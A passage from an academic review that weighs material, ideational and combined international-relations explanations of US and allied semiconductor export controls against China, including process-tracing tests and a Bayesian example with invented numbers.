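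Waltz's defence applies less to industrial-interest explanations. Sales figures change every quarter and lobbying leaves records, so these explanations can and should predict timing. The order in which states act is a fairer test of the structural arguments than the exact date. Relative gains imply that Japan would restrict equipment before the Netherlands did, and Japan's controls did take effect first. But the gap was under two months, and both governments had announced their plans in the same month after negotiations with Washington, so the order is very weak support for the theory.

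## Ideational explanations: narratives, identity, norms and securitisation

Ideational explanations try to account for the choices that material conditions leave open. Most of them come from constructivists, scholars of international relations who argue that states learn what to want and whom to fear through their dealings with others. Constructivists accept that factories and revenues matter, but they doubt that anyone can infer a policy from these without knowing how officials interpret them.

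### Identity and interests

In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), a reply to Waltz, Alexander Wendt agreed that no authority stands above states but argued that rivalry does not follow from this. Two states that meet for the first time have no reason yet to be enemies. One makes a move, the other interprets it and responds, and after many rounds each has a settled view of the other. If the moves were hostile, both may end up in the insecure world that Waltz described. A state's interests form through this process, because it cannot know what it wants from another state before it has some idea of who that state is.

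Wendt pointed out that 500 British nuclear weapons worry the United States less than five North Korean ones. American chip policy shows a similar contrast. In the late 2010s TSMC and Samsung overtook Intel in making the most advanced chips, and Washington responded by offering both companies subsidies to build factories in America. It put China's SMIC, which was years behind all three, on the Entity List. Capability in chips alone cannot explain that difference. A realist would say it arises because Taiwan and South Korea depend on American military protection, while China is a nuclear-armed rival. Wendt could answer that protection is itself a relationship, which the parties built over decades. They would then disagree about whether the alliance counts as a material or an ideational cause, and chip policy cannot settle that.

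Wendt's *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) makes a more testable argument, that states may go along with a shared idea because others force them to, because it serves their interests, or because they believe it is right. While American pressure lasts, a Dutch export control looks the same in all three cases. If the pressure stopped, a government that had complied under threat should relax its controls, while one that had come to believe in them should keep them.

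However, Wendt's theory is about as abstract as Waltz's. Wendt deliberately set domestic politics aside, so his theory explains the timing and details of a control no better than Waltz's does. Explaining these requires evidence about particular officials and what they said.

### Norms and the wording of controls

In *The Culture of National Security* (1996), which he edited, Peter Katzenstein distinguished norms that regulate what a government does, such as a rule against arming an adversary, from norms that define what kind of actor it is, such as what a country must do to count as an ally.

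In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how norms spread. Committed advocates first persuade a small group of governments. After a tipping point, often when about a third of all states have signed up, others follow quickly for the sake of their reputation. Eventually people stop questioning the norm. By number of governments, controls on chipmaking equipment are far from that tipping point. But Finnemore and Sikkink also argued that some states matter more than others, because a norm has little effect without them. For lithography machines those states are the Netherlands and Japan, and both adopted controls within a year of the American ones.

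They also point out that a norm carries a sense of obligation, so governments that break one tend to explain themselves, and these explanations are evidence of the norm. When American officials explained why they still needed landmines in Korea, they showed that they recognised a growing norm against the weapon. Dutch and Japanese officials insisted in 2023 that their controls targeted no particular country, which can be read in the same way. Both countries belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is founded partly on that principle, and officials who did not care about it would have had less reason to deny breaking it.

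A government might also avoid naming China because it fears retaliation, which is a material motive, or because it lacks the legal power to do so. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) traces the strategies of the United States, China and the European Union to internal features such as constitutional powers and legal institutions, whereas many other scholars emphasise relative power and perceived threats. The remark by German officials that only sanctions can single out a state fits this institutional account well. The explanations are not fully separate, because laws often preserve older norms, but wording that a government's lawyers required is poor evidence of what its ministers believe.

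### Securitisation, step by step

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They studied how an issue becomes a security issue, leaving aside whether the danger is real. A speaker with authority declares that something valuable, usually the state or nation, faces a threat to its survival, and asks an audience to accept measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Until the audience agrees, there is only a "securitising move". They noted that economic threats fit the theory awkwardly, since a market economy is supposed to expose firms to failure. Chips fit more easily because armies use them.

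*Küresel Teknoloji Liderliği Rekabetinde Yarı İletkenler* (Yıldız, 2026), a Turkish article on the American and Chinese chip industries, applies this scheme to both countries. The table draws on that analysis, except for the audiences, which are inferred. Yıldız describes the audience only as society in general, but the people whose agreement matters are a narrower group.

| Step | United States | China |
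|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Presidents, the national security adviser, the Commerce Department | Xi Jinping and state bodies |
| Threatened object | The security and military lead of the United States and its allies | The security and independence of the Chinese state |
| Declared threat | China's progress in chips and its access to Western technology | Reliance on technology that foreigners control |
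| Audience | Congress, chip companies, allied governments | Party and state agencies, Chinese companies |
| Exceptional measure | Licence requirements for a whole country, including for goods made abroad | Very large state funds, limits on the use of American chips, bans on mineral exports |

The most interesting contrast, in the third row, is that American officials openly call China the threat, while Chinese officials, Yıldız observes, have avoided describing the United States that way and speak about dependence instead. If security talk merely reflected a two-sided rivalry, one might expect both sides to use more similar language. The difference also has a material reason, since China needed American chips and the United States did not need Chinese ones.

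The article is a weak test of securitisation theory. Yıldız sets out to test two hypotheses. The first is that both governments treat every stage of the chip supply chain as a matter of national security, and the second is that Washington tries to hold China back while Beijing tries to catch up. Waltz would have predicted the second without any theory of language. Yıldız describes no systematic method for collecting or coding documents, and infers from both governments' unusual policies that securitisation succeeded. This inference skips the question of whether an audience accepted the issue as a threat, which is what distinguishes the theory from a simple account of threats and responses.

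In the American case, it is hard to identify the audience whose acceptance securitisation requires. The Commerce Department issued the October 2022 controls under powers that Congress had granted in 2018, and the rules began to take effect the same day, before the public could comment. Nobody outside the executive branch had to agree. Companies complied, but the law required them to. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidises American chip factories and passed the Senate by 64 votes to 33, is a clearer sign of acceptance, but the senators were voting for spending in their own states rather than a ban on sales.

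Official emergency language also needs careful interpretation. Yıldız quotes a 2019 order in which President Trump called foreign technology an unusual and extraordinary threat. This sounds like a textbook securitising move, but the wording also comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president use its powers only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat". Any order under that law will therefore contain the phrase.

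*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews the academic and policy literature and concludes that the securitisation of AI largely drives the cold-war comparison, because officials and commentators see AI's civilian and military uses as vital to national security. A literature review can show that this framing is common, but not that it changed an export rule.

### From "capitalist peace" to great-power competition

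*Narrating and Practising the US–China “Tech War”* (Bode, Ducci and Lee, 2025) is the most thorough study of the language of American officials. It examines how they came to see economic ties with China as a danger after decades of encouraging them. Bode, Ducci and Lee argue that officials gradually replaced one master narrative, a dominant storyline that organises how policymakers understand a whole area, with another.

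They collected 118 official documents from January 2009 to March 2024 by searching government archives for keywords such as "technology" and "China". Fifteen came from the Obama administrations, 48 from the first Trump administration and 55 from the Biden administration. The set includes speeches, press briefings, executive orders and messages to Congress.

For Bode and colleagues, a narrative has a plot, a cast of characters and a lesson about what to do. They began with plots that they expected to find from the literature and a first reading, then revised them as they worked through the documents. "Interdependence" and "cooperation" belonged to the older, liberal story. The newer, realist story had four main plots:

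- **Techno-nationalism:** a nation's security, prosperity and stability depend on technological leadership.
- **Strategic industries:** some sectors, such as semiconductors, are too important to leave to the market.
- **Supply-chain vulnerability:** reliance on China for essential goods is dangerous.
- **Democracies versus autocracies:** the rivalry is a contest between political systems.

They also coded how officials described China and the United States, and what lessons they drew.

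The older master narrative is the "capitalist peace", the belief that free trade makes countries interdependent and so less likely to fight. In 2009 President Obama said Americans admired China's "extraordinary commitment to science and research". His administration encouraged American companies to sell technology there, and in 2015 it reached an agreement with Beijing on cyber espionage.

Bode and colleagues find the first clear signs of change in Obama's second term. China published its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. The following year the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy, which aimed to outmatch Chinese and Russian defences with technologies such as AI, treated both countries as adversaries of equal rank. In December 2016 Obama stopped a Chinese-backed company from buying the American business of Aixtron, a German chip-equipment firm. It was only the third time in more than 25 years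 that a president had prohibited a foreign investment.

The Trump administration rejected the old story. Its 2017 National Security Strategy said it was false to assume that engagement would turn rivals into "benign actors and trustworthy partners". The story about supply chains entered official language in 2020, when the pandemic left the United States short of protective equipment and medicines. Leading Democrats were changing their minds too. In a 2018 essay, Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who both later held senior posts under President Biden, conceded that China had not liberalised as Washington had hoped. Biden's officials kept the realist story, gave semiconductors a larger part in it and emphasised the contest between democracies and autocracies.

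According to Bode and colleagues, many officials repeated and adjusted the new story until separating the two countries' technology industries came to seem natural, though nobody had planned this. They trace the phrase "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's slogan for strict controls on a few technologies, to Robert Gates, who promoted the idea as defence secretary in 2010.

The study documents a real change in official language and covers the governments that adopted the most important controls. Its main limit, stated in the paper, is that it examines how officials gave the tech war its meaning "instead of delving into causal mechanisms". It therefore does not claim that a different narrative would have led to a different export rule. It also does not analyse the October 2022 rule in detail, and it leaves a closer study of AI to others.

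The evidence for the early period is thin because the collection contains only about two documents a year for Obama, compared with twelve for Trump and seventeen for Biden. The increase suggests that officials were talking more about China and technology. But concern about Chinese technology predates Obama's presidency. In 2004, a commission that advises Congress on China called the country's growing technological capabilities a direct national security concern. The coding was also designed to capture shared meanings rather than to be replicable, so another team might sort the same speeches differently.

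Some of the evidence for ideational explanations goes beyond speeches. The first Trump administration contained three factions that drew different lessons about China. Trump and his trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, wanted better terms of trade and did not call for decoupling. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin gave priority to economic and financial stability. Vice President Mike Pence and the trade adviser Peter Navarro wanted permanent barriers around technology. All three factions faced the same balance of power, so that balance cannot explain why they disagreed. Their beliefs may have differed. Their jobs may also have divided them, since a treasury secretary has to consider how financial markets will react, and the Treasury reportedly opposed a complete ban on Huawei.

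Bode and colleagues also mention that Americans told a similar story of decline in the 1980s, with Japan and Germany as the technological rivals. In 1987 the United States put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods in a dispute over chips, but it did not try to cut Japan off from chipmaking technology. Fear of losing a technological lead was evidently not enough to produce a policy of denial. Constructivists would explain this by saying that Japan was a friend, while realists would point out that it had American troops on its soil and no nuclear weapons.

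### American and Chinese identity

*National Identity and Strategic Competition* (Zhang, 2026) compares how the American and Chinese governments fit technology into stories about their own nations. In the American story, the United States must keep its lead in technology to remain secure and preserve its place in the world. In the Chinese story, technological self-reliance is part of the country's recovery from past weakness. Because Americans fear decline and Chinese leaders fear renewed dependence, each side considers its own measures defensive and the other's hostile. Zhang concludes that these identities intensify the rivalry, because a concession can look like weakness or humiliation at home.

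This short conference paper examines official documents from 2018 to 2025 but gives neither the number of documents nor a coding scheme, so readers cannot tell whether the quotations are typical. A bigger problem is that both governments were already using the language of rivalry by 2018, which leaves the paper no earlier period against which to measure a change. National identity also tends to change slowly. Americans believed in their country's special mission in 2009, when Obama was praising Chinese science, and still did in 2022.

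Within a few months in 2025, Washington approved the H20 sales and China suspended its new rare-earth controls. If identity made compromise as difficult as Zhang claims, neither government should have backed down this quickly. Zhang could reply that both governments presented the outcome to their own citizens as a victory, but that would mean identity shaped the presentation more than the policy.

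### Security language in Japan, South Korea and Europe

Other governments share much of this vocabulary but can use it for different domestic purposes. Wijaya and Hayes (2023), in *State Transformation and Social Forces Under the Shadow of Economic Security*, note that Japan's economic security policy sounds much like the Biden administration's, with its references to resilient supply chains and strategic partnerships. They warn against concluding from this that Tokyo is simply drawing closer to Washington, and look instead at how the policy reorganised the Japanese state and its ties with different social groups.

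*Geoeconomic Industrial Policies* (Wiegand, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, compares chip policies in Japan and South Korea from January 2020 to July 2025. Because governments may be unclear or misleading about their aims, Wiegand checks whether each policy instrument suited its stated goal and whether that goal was plausible in context. Few of the other discourse studies take such a precaution.

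South Korea emphasised national security more than Japan did. Wiegand calls this "partial securitization", and found that the instruments did not always match the stated goals. Support such as subsidies made up 19 of the 24 South Korean instruments in the thesis and six of the seven Japanese ones. The thesis covers industrial policy, so it does not include Japan's equipment controls of July 2023. Japan's government spoke less about national security than South Korea's, yet it was the one that restricted exports. Security language, at least in industrial policy, is therefore a poor predictor of export controls. The material explanation fits this case better, because Japan makes the equipment that Washington most wanted to restrict.

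*Walking on eggshells* (2024), in the *Pacific Review*, uses securitisation theory to examine South Korea's position. Washington treats China's technical progress as a threat, which turns ordinary business between Korean and Chinese chip companies into a political issue. Seoul has tried to prevent this. It wants security guarantees from Washington without sacrificing its relationship with Beijing. In the theory's terms, the American government made a securitising move and the South Korean government, as part of the audience, did not fully accept it. Such refusals are valuable evidence, because a theory that found successful securitisation everywhere could not explain why states respond differently. The reason for Seoul's refusal remains open, and the size of its chip trade with China is an obvious candidate.

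In Europe, the timing suggests that political language about chips changed in response to events. The European Commission's industrial strategy of March 2020 did not mention semiconductors, according to a history of the EU Chips Act by interface, a European think tank. Talk of "digital sovereignty" was already common in Brussels at the time, but it had not made chips a priority. The Commission proposed the act less than two years later, after the pandemic had made Europeans worry about their reliance on foreign suppliers and their shrinking share of chip manufacturing.

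### Whether officials' words are only justification

The mismatches in Japan and South Korea suggest a general objection, which is that officials may choose a policy for power or profit and then justify it in more respectable terms. Governments have good reasons to cite security whatever their motives. American emergency law requires a security justification. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow members to restrict trade to protect their essential security interests, and the United States relied on this exception when China challenged its chip controls at the WTO in December 2022. Security is also an easier argument to make to an ally than commercial advantage. If officials would have said the same things anyway, researchers cannot tell from their speeches why they acted.

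Bode and colleagues found that the hostile picture of China took shape several years before the controls of 2022, so officials did not invent it afterwards to defend them. That answers the crudest version of this objection, but a third factor could have produced both the narrative and the policy. China's economy and armed forces were growing throughout the period, and China stated its ambitions openly in the "Made in China 2025" plan. Bode and colleagues themselves attribute the narrative's spread partly to the pandemic and to China's shipments of dual-use technology to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. A realist could accept nearly all of their history and still regard the narrative as the way officials noticed a change in power.

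Constructivists have a better reply, which does not depend on anyone's sincerity. Ronald Krebs and Patrick Jackson argued in *Twisting tongues and twisting arms* (2007) that rhetoric can work through coercion, without persuading anyone. It is almost impossible to observe whether a politician has changed his mind, but easier to see whether he has no publicly acceptable answer left. In their model, a speaker offers a general way of seeing an issue, the frame, and a conclusion said to follow from it, the implication. An opponent may contest either one. If the public will not tolerate any available answer, the opponent has to give way, even if he remains unconvinced.

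In the chip debate, the frame is that China's technological progress threatens American security, and the implication is that companies should not sell China advanced processors. A chip executive in 2022 could hardly tell Congress that revenue mattered more than national security, but he could accept the frame and dispute only the implication, by arguing that a ban would help Chinese competitors and so weaken the United States. Cynical officials face the same pressure. Once they have told the public that a chip could strengthen the Chinese army, rivals can quote that warning against officials who later want to allow its sale.

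To support this reply, researchers would need a case in which material incentives favoured one policy, earlier public statements favoured another, and policy followed the statements. They would also need evidence that the statements influenced the decision. Minutes or interviews might show that officials dropped an option they preferred because they could not defend it in public, or that they gave the same reasons in private, where they had no audience to impress. The studies by Bode and colleagues, Yıldız and Zhang rely mainly on public documents, so they cannot provide this evidence.

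For most American regulations, a company can ask a court to decide whether the agency's explanation makes sense. Congress exempted export controls from most of that review in the 2018 law, so lawmakers, the press and allies have to hold officials to the reasons they give.

The slogan "small yard, high fence" seems to have constrained the Biden administration's chip controls only modestly. The October 2022 rule left out ordinary consumer chips, as the slogan implied, but the administration then widened its controls several times, ending with the AI Diffusion Rule. The slogan did little to prevent this because officials could describe each addition as one more sensitive technology inside the yard.

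The H20 decision is a harder test because it reversed a policy. Members of Congress objected, repeating the government's own security arguments, but the Trump administration approved the sales anyway. Its officials still appealed to technological rivalry with China, as well as to business interests, but now to justify selling chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

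## Accounts that combine the two, and what evidence can tell them apart

Several theories combine material and ideational explanations. A government may respond to a real shift in power, but only after its leaders notice the shift and decide that it is dangerous. These theories fit the history of chip controls better than purely material or purely ideational ones do, partly because they include more causes, which also makes them harder to disprove.

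### Balance of threat

Stephen Walt, an American realist, argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against whichever state most threatens them, which may not be the strongest. That would explain why most rich countries did not join the Soviet Union during the Cold War, even though the American coalition was much stronger. Threat depends on a state's total power, its distance, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions appear. The theory therefore combines three material factors with one that depends on other states' beliefs.

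Walt's view helps explain why Japan and the Netherlands restricted sales to China even though the United States has more control over the chip industry, a question balance-of-power theory leaves open. But Walt gave the four ingredients no fixed weights. Legro and Moravcsik (1999), in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, quote his admission that nobody can tell in advance which will matter most in a given case. His view can therefore explain whichever country adopts the stricter controls, by citing Japan's proximity to China or Dutch officials' greater distrust of China's intentions.

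*Semiconductor and ICT Industrial Policy in the US and EU* (Donnelly 2023) uses the difference between Waltz and Walt to classify policies. A government following Waltz's logic builds up its own industry whether or not anyone threatens it. One following Walt's logic does so only while it fears a particular country. A liberal government leaves production to global supply chains. Donnelly then uses congruence analysis to compare what the United States, the EU institutions, France and Germany did from 2019 to 2023 with what each theory predicts.

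Donnelly finds that the first Trump administration began by trying to weaken China's economy relative to America's and spoke more about security threats towards the end. Under Biden, both parties described China as a threat, which made it possible to pass the CHIPS and Science Act with about $54 billion for semiconductors.

Europe moved towards a threat-based policy later and less fully. In September 2021 the European Commission justified its plans for chip production by pointing to shortages, without mentioning a military threat. Two commissioners then disagreed about subsidies. Thierry Breton wanted independence from global supply chains, while Margrethe Vestager thought Europe should accept some dependence on foreign producers. The member states were divided too. France told telecoms companies in 2020 that they would lose their licences if they chose Huawei for their 5G networks, while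 Germany's state railway gave Huawei a 5G contract over the objections of two governing parties. The member states' preferences mattered a great deal because they were to provide almost all of the €43 billion in the EU Chips Act. Donnelly concludes that these differences weakened Europe's turn towards a threat-based policy, which the Commission clearly adopted only in its Economic Security Strategy of June 2023.

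The comparison shows that American and European policies differed in ways that the rise of China alone cannot explain. It is less successful at separating Waltz's explanation from Walt's, because the CHIPS Act was meant both to make the United States more self-sufficient, as Waltz would expect, and to answer a threat from China, as Walt would. Donnelly chooses between them largely on the basis of the reasons officials gave, which may have been only justification. The term "national preferences" is also ambiguous, since Germany's attachment to open trade could be a conviction or could reflect how much its companies earn from exports.

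### Neoclassical realism and American decoupling

Neoclassical realists agree with Waltz that the distribution of power matters most, but argue that it affects policy only through a state's domestic politics and its leaders' perceptions. Perception is therefore an "intervening variable", a link between cause and outcome.

In *U.S. Technological Decoupling from China*, Wu, Lee and Tangonan (2024) apply this theory to American policy since 2001. They measure technological power by patent applications and count a rising country as strong once it reaches 40 percent of the leader's total. They use official documents to judge whether each administration saw China as a collaborator, a competitor or a challenger that might overtake the United States.

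| Period | China's patent applications relative to America's | American view of China | American policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2012 | Rise from 4% to 35.9% | Collaborator | No decoupling |
| 2013–2016 | Pass 40% in 2014 and reach 76.1% | Collaborator, with some wariness | Limited measures, taken alone |
| 2017–2020 | Overtake in 2019 and reach 117.9% | Competitor | Wider measures, taken alone, that also target foreign firms |
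| 2021–2022 | 116.7% in 2021 | Challenger | Wider measures, coordinated with allies |

Twice in this period, American policy did not follow changes in China's power. China crossed the 40 percent line in 2014, but the Obama administration kept up its scientific cooperation with Beijing. In 2021 China's ratio fell slightly, yet American policy hardened. Wu and her co-authors say American perceptions of China explain both cases. By 2021, they argue, China's plan to spread its own technical standards had persuaded Washington that China wanted to rewrite international rules.

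Wu and colleagues take their evidence for threat perception mainly from the National Security Strategies of 2010, 2015, 2017 and 2022. Administrations use these documents both to describe threats and to set out policy, so Wu and colleagues don't measure the supposed cause separately from the outcome. They also concede that threat perception in their paper is "mainly based on" changes in relative technological strength. Perception adds to the explanation only if it doesn't simply follow power, and in that case they need to say where it comes from.

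The power measure has problems too. It counts patents in every field, but China was still well behind in advanced chips, the field that Washington chose to restrict. And one of the first decoupling measures they list, a 31 percent duty on Chinese solar cells, dates from 2012, two years before China reached their threshold.

### Ideas where interests are unclear

Judith Goldstein and Robert Keohane proposed a more limited role for beliefs in their edited collection *Ideas and Foreign Policy* (1993). When leaders know what they want but not which policy will achieve it, a belief about cause and effect can serve as a road map. Ideas can also help governments choose among agreements that would suit them about equally well. Once a government has built an idea into its laws and agencies, the idea can influence policy long after its original supporters have left.

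Chip controls involve much uncertainty of this kind. In 2022 nobody could calculate whether cutting China off would hold it back for a decade or push it into building its own complete industry. Two officials who both wanted to preserve America's lead could therefore disagree. One who expected denial to work would favour broad controls, while one who expected it to backfire might prefer to sell China slightly weaker chips, as Lutnick did in 2025. ASML's lost sales are much easier to estimate, so beliefs should have less influence on how the Dutch government judges that cost.

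Goldstein and Keohane started by assuming that power and self-interest explain everything, and asked researchers to find evidence against that assumption. But in his chapter of the same book, on the origins of state sovereignty, Stephen Krasner argued that rulers mostly used ideas to justify what they were already doing. The theory is also easy to apply too widely, since almost every important policy has uncertain effects. To use it fairly, a researcher has to show, with evidence other than disagreement among officials, that those officials could not work out their interests.

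### Whether a combined account can be wrong

Legro and Moravcsik argue that realists who add perceptions and domestic politics to their theory have given up what made it realist. In their view, power has become one cause among many, and the theory now excludes little except irrational or wholly selfless behaviour. They also criticise Grieco's relative-gains formula on these grounds, because he let a state's sensitivity to falling behind depend partly on its past experience.

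The label matters for chip policy because it determines which theory a result is taken to support. If two presidents faced the same Chinese capabilities but chose different controls because they perceived China differently, their perceptions would explain the difference. Calling that explanation realist would obscure evidence for the ideational account.

Narizny (2017), in *On Systemic Paradigms and Domestic Politics*, called neoclassical realism incoherent and urged scholars to abandon it. The replies appeared in *Neoclassical Realism and Its Critics* (2018), an exchange of letters by Fiammenghi, Rosato and colleagues. Jeffrey Taliaferro, Steven Lobell and Norrin Ripsman defended the theory. They pointed out that governments as different as those of Australia, France, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia joined the American "war on terror" after September 2001, and concluded that international pressure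 must have an effect of its own. Narizny answered that this did not address his objection that neoclassical realists have no principled rule for combining international and domestic causes.

Sebastian Rosato and Joseph Parent took a third position in the exchange. They found that great powers between 1816 and 1990 responded promptly to rivals' military build-ups and innovations about 80 percent of the time, so structure alone explains most of this behaviour. Their finding is a good reason not to add beliefs to an explanation too quickly. But arms races between great powers are very different from a Dutch decision about lithography licences, and most governments that control chip technology are not great powers.

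Brian Rathbun, another political scientist, suggested in 2008 how neoclassical realism could avoid becoming a collection of ad hoc explanations. Researchers should first establish what a state ideally ought to do given its position, then use domestic politics and ideas to explain its mistakes. This would constrain the theory, but it is hard to apply to chips. Realists disagree about whether denying chips to China is wise, so they have no agreed standard for calling either the controls or their relaxation a mistake.

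Evidence can count against a combined account if researchers measure perception before they look at policy. Suppose intelligence assessments from 2024 and 2025 showed no change in how American officials judged the Chinese threat. Wu and colleagues expected stricter controls if China kept advancing and Washington still felt threatened, so the H20 approval would count against them. If they inferred from the softer policy that officials must have felt less threatened, their theory could not be shown to be wrong. *Process tracing*, a guide from the British education charity TASO, sensibly advises that the more a researcher changes a hypothesis to fit contrary evidence, the more important it is to test new predictions from it.

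### Five tests

Process tracing means reconstructing a decision step by step and looking for evidence we would expect under one explanation but not under its rivals. According to Jacobs (2013) in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, researchers who want to show that an idea mattered must establish that decision-makers held it, that it influenced their choice, and that it came from somewhere other than the material situation they faced. The table applies this reasoning to chip controls.

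| Test | Material prediction | Ideational prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Policy changes while the balance of power does not | Sales, lobbying or foreign pressure changed first | New officials or a new doctrine came first |
| Governments in similar positions adopt different policies | A closer look reveals different losses or exposure to pressure | The governments held different beliefs or followed different norms |
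| Researchers compare private deliberation with public speech | Officials privately discuss revenue, retaliation and penalties, whatever they say in public | Officials give much the same reasons in private |
| Researchers look for beliefs that predate the pressure | The arguments appear with the pressure and fade when it ends | Officials held the belief earlier and keep it afterwards |
| Governments face costly choices | They stop where the losses exceed the gains, or demand compensation | They accept losses that their material interests would forbid |

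A combined account predicts that power shifts first, then perceptions change, and then policy follows. Evidence that policy changed before perceptions did would count against this kind of account.

The first test also works in reverse, because a policy that stays the same while incentives change suggests a firm belief. Jacobs cites Goldstein's work on American trade in the decades after the Second World War, when Congress and successive presidents kept lowering tariffs even as the country's trade position worsened and industries lobbied for protection. With chips, however, a stable military balance does not rule out material causes, because company revenues and threats of retaliation can change within months.

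Comparing similar governments is difficult because no two are in quite the same position. Japan and the Netherlands both make essential chipmaking equipment, but Japan is closer to China, and its firms compete with American ones in more markets. A researcher can always find another material difference, so to keep the test fair, they should decide which differences count before looking at the policies.

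Private records are often the best evidence of what officials believed, and omissions can be revealing too. Jacobs studied the German officials who designed the first public pension system in 1889. They thought of it as insurance, and nobody in the records of their closed meetings mentioned the risk that a later government might raid the fund, as one did within 30 years. Opponents of the fund would have benefited from raising this risk, so their silence suggests that they too overlooked it because they thought of the pension as insurance. Few such records are public for chips, and officials are not always candid in private meetings, since they also use them to win over colleagues.

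Checking whether a belief existed before the policy it is supposed to explain is what methodologists call a "hoop test". Failing the test seriously weakens an explanation, but passing it proves little. The explanation based on the hostile American narrative about China passes, because that narrative took shape years before the October 2022 controls. But officials may have picked, from the many ideas in circulation, the one that suited their interests. Stronger evidence would be that someone who held the belief gained authority shortly before the policy changed, provided that nobody had appointed that person to justify a decision already made.

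The final test is whether a government adopts a policy despite large material losses. Jacobs describes a study by Alastair Iain Johnston of why China became more cooperative on arms control in the 1980s and 1990s. Chinese officials had met Western experts and might have absorbed their views. But China mostly joined agreements that barely limited its armed forces and stayed out of those that would have constrained them, so Johnston concluded that it wanted a better image. For a chip supplier, the equivalent is a control that costs its own companies a great deal and brings neither American compensation nor relief from American threats. The government would then be acting even though the earlier condition, B + C > L, did not hold. The test works only if the researcher estimates B, the security benefit, independently, because otherwise a large enough B can justify any loss.

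### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayesian reasoning shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It multiplies the odds held before seeing the evidence by the ratio of two probabilities:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the ideational account is true) ÷ P(evidence if the material account is true)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher considers the two accounts equally likely explanations of an allied government's controls, so the odds are 1 to 1. The researcher then finds an internal memo, written before any American pressure, in which the trade ministry recommends the controls on security grounds. The probability of finding such a memo is 0.6 if the ideational account is true and 0.2 if the material account is true. The new odds are 0.6 ÷ 0.2, or 3 to 1 in favour of the ideational account, which is a probability of 0.75.

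Now suppose the evidence is a speech in which the minister cites national security. The probability of such a speech is again 0.6 under the ideational account, but it is 0.55 under the material one, because a minister acting for money or under pressure would probably say the same thing. The odds in favor of the ideational account rise only to about 1.1 to 1, a probability of 52 percent. A quotation that fits an account perfectly may be almost no evidence for it if the quotation is nearly as likely under the other account.

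Ten such speeches would raise the odds to about 2.4 to 1 if they were independent. If the minister's staff wrote all ten from the same briefing note, the ten together would raise the odds little more than one speech would.

If the archives are complete, failing to find the memo is also evidence. Its absence has a probability of 0.4 under the ideational account and 0.8 under the material one, so the odds in favor of the ideational account fall to 1 to 2. If the archives are closed, the researcher would probably find nothing under either account, so the odds hardly change.

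The same arithmetic shows the problem with a theory that can explain every result. If a combined account gives strict controls and no controls the same probability, neither outcome can count heavily for or against it. The combined account also needs its own probabilities as a third hypothesis, because the calculation above compares only two.

### Few states and one dominant influence

Only about seven governments control important parts of the chip supply chain: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan and China. Security benefits, American pressure, lost sales, distance from China, legal powers and perceived threat could each help explain why their policies differ. With so few governments, researchers cannot find ones that differ in only one of these six factors. Jacobs (2011), in *Process Tracing and Ideational Theories*, adds that "material interest" covers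 many explanations, because a politician may be serving the whole country, one industry or their own career, and each goal can make a different policy rational.

The seven cases are not independent either. The Japanese and Dutch controls followed negotiations with Washington. Donnelly finds that European resources and laws for chip production followed American initiatives, partly because the Commission feared that American subsidies would lure companies away. Even China's policy is partly a response to American controls. If four allies tighten their rules after one American campaign, a researcher may be counting the effects of one decision as four separate cases.

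American influence also combines the causes that researchers want to separate. The officials who warn an ally about penalties can share intelligence about China's army at the same meeting. Pressure and persuasion then increase together, and either could explain the resulting control. Jacobs gives a similar example from the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev introduced new ideas about security when economic weakness and a Western arms build-up already gave Moscow reasons to seek better relations. Those conditions may also have helped bring a leader with such ideas to power.

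Researchers can make more comparisons by looking inside each country, as Andrew Bennett did in a study of Soviet and Russian military interventions. The army as a whole stood to gain money and influence from fighting, but veterans of the failed war in Afghanistan were among those in the military who most fiercely opposed the later war in Chechnya. Their experience explains this division better than the army's shared interest does. Researchers could similarly compare ministries, officials with different careers, or controls on different machines. These comparisons would better explain one government's policy, but they would not give researchers more governments on which to test a general theory.

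Jacobs warns that researchers will exaggerate the influence of ideas if they study only decisions where ideas were likely to matter. The American decision is such a case, because officials were making an uncertain bet on China's future. A Dutch or Japanese decision, with large sales at stake and Washington pressing for controls, is a harder test for ideational explanations.

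## Why the United States imposed its controls in October 2022

A fairly small group of White House officials designed the October 2022 controls, and several of them had proposed restricting China's chip industry before they entered government. Other senior officials thought a broad ban would backfire. The fullest account of the dispute is Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia's report on President Biden's China strategy for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. They interviewed 33 former members of the administration. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), an article from a news site about China's economy, covers many of the same events and draws on accounts from more than two dozen officials from the Biden administration and both Trump administrations.

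### The officials from Georgetown

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, was already working on proposals to limit China's access to chips during the first Trump administration. Its director, Jason Matheny, became Biden's deputy assistant for technology and national security. Tarun Chhabra became senior director for technology at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan also moved from CSET into the administration. Chris McGuire, who joined them, had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to study AI and defence. According to The Wire China, the group had instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment before Biden took office.

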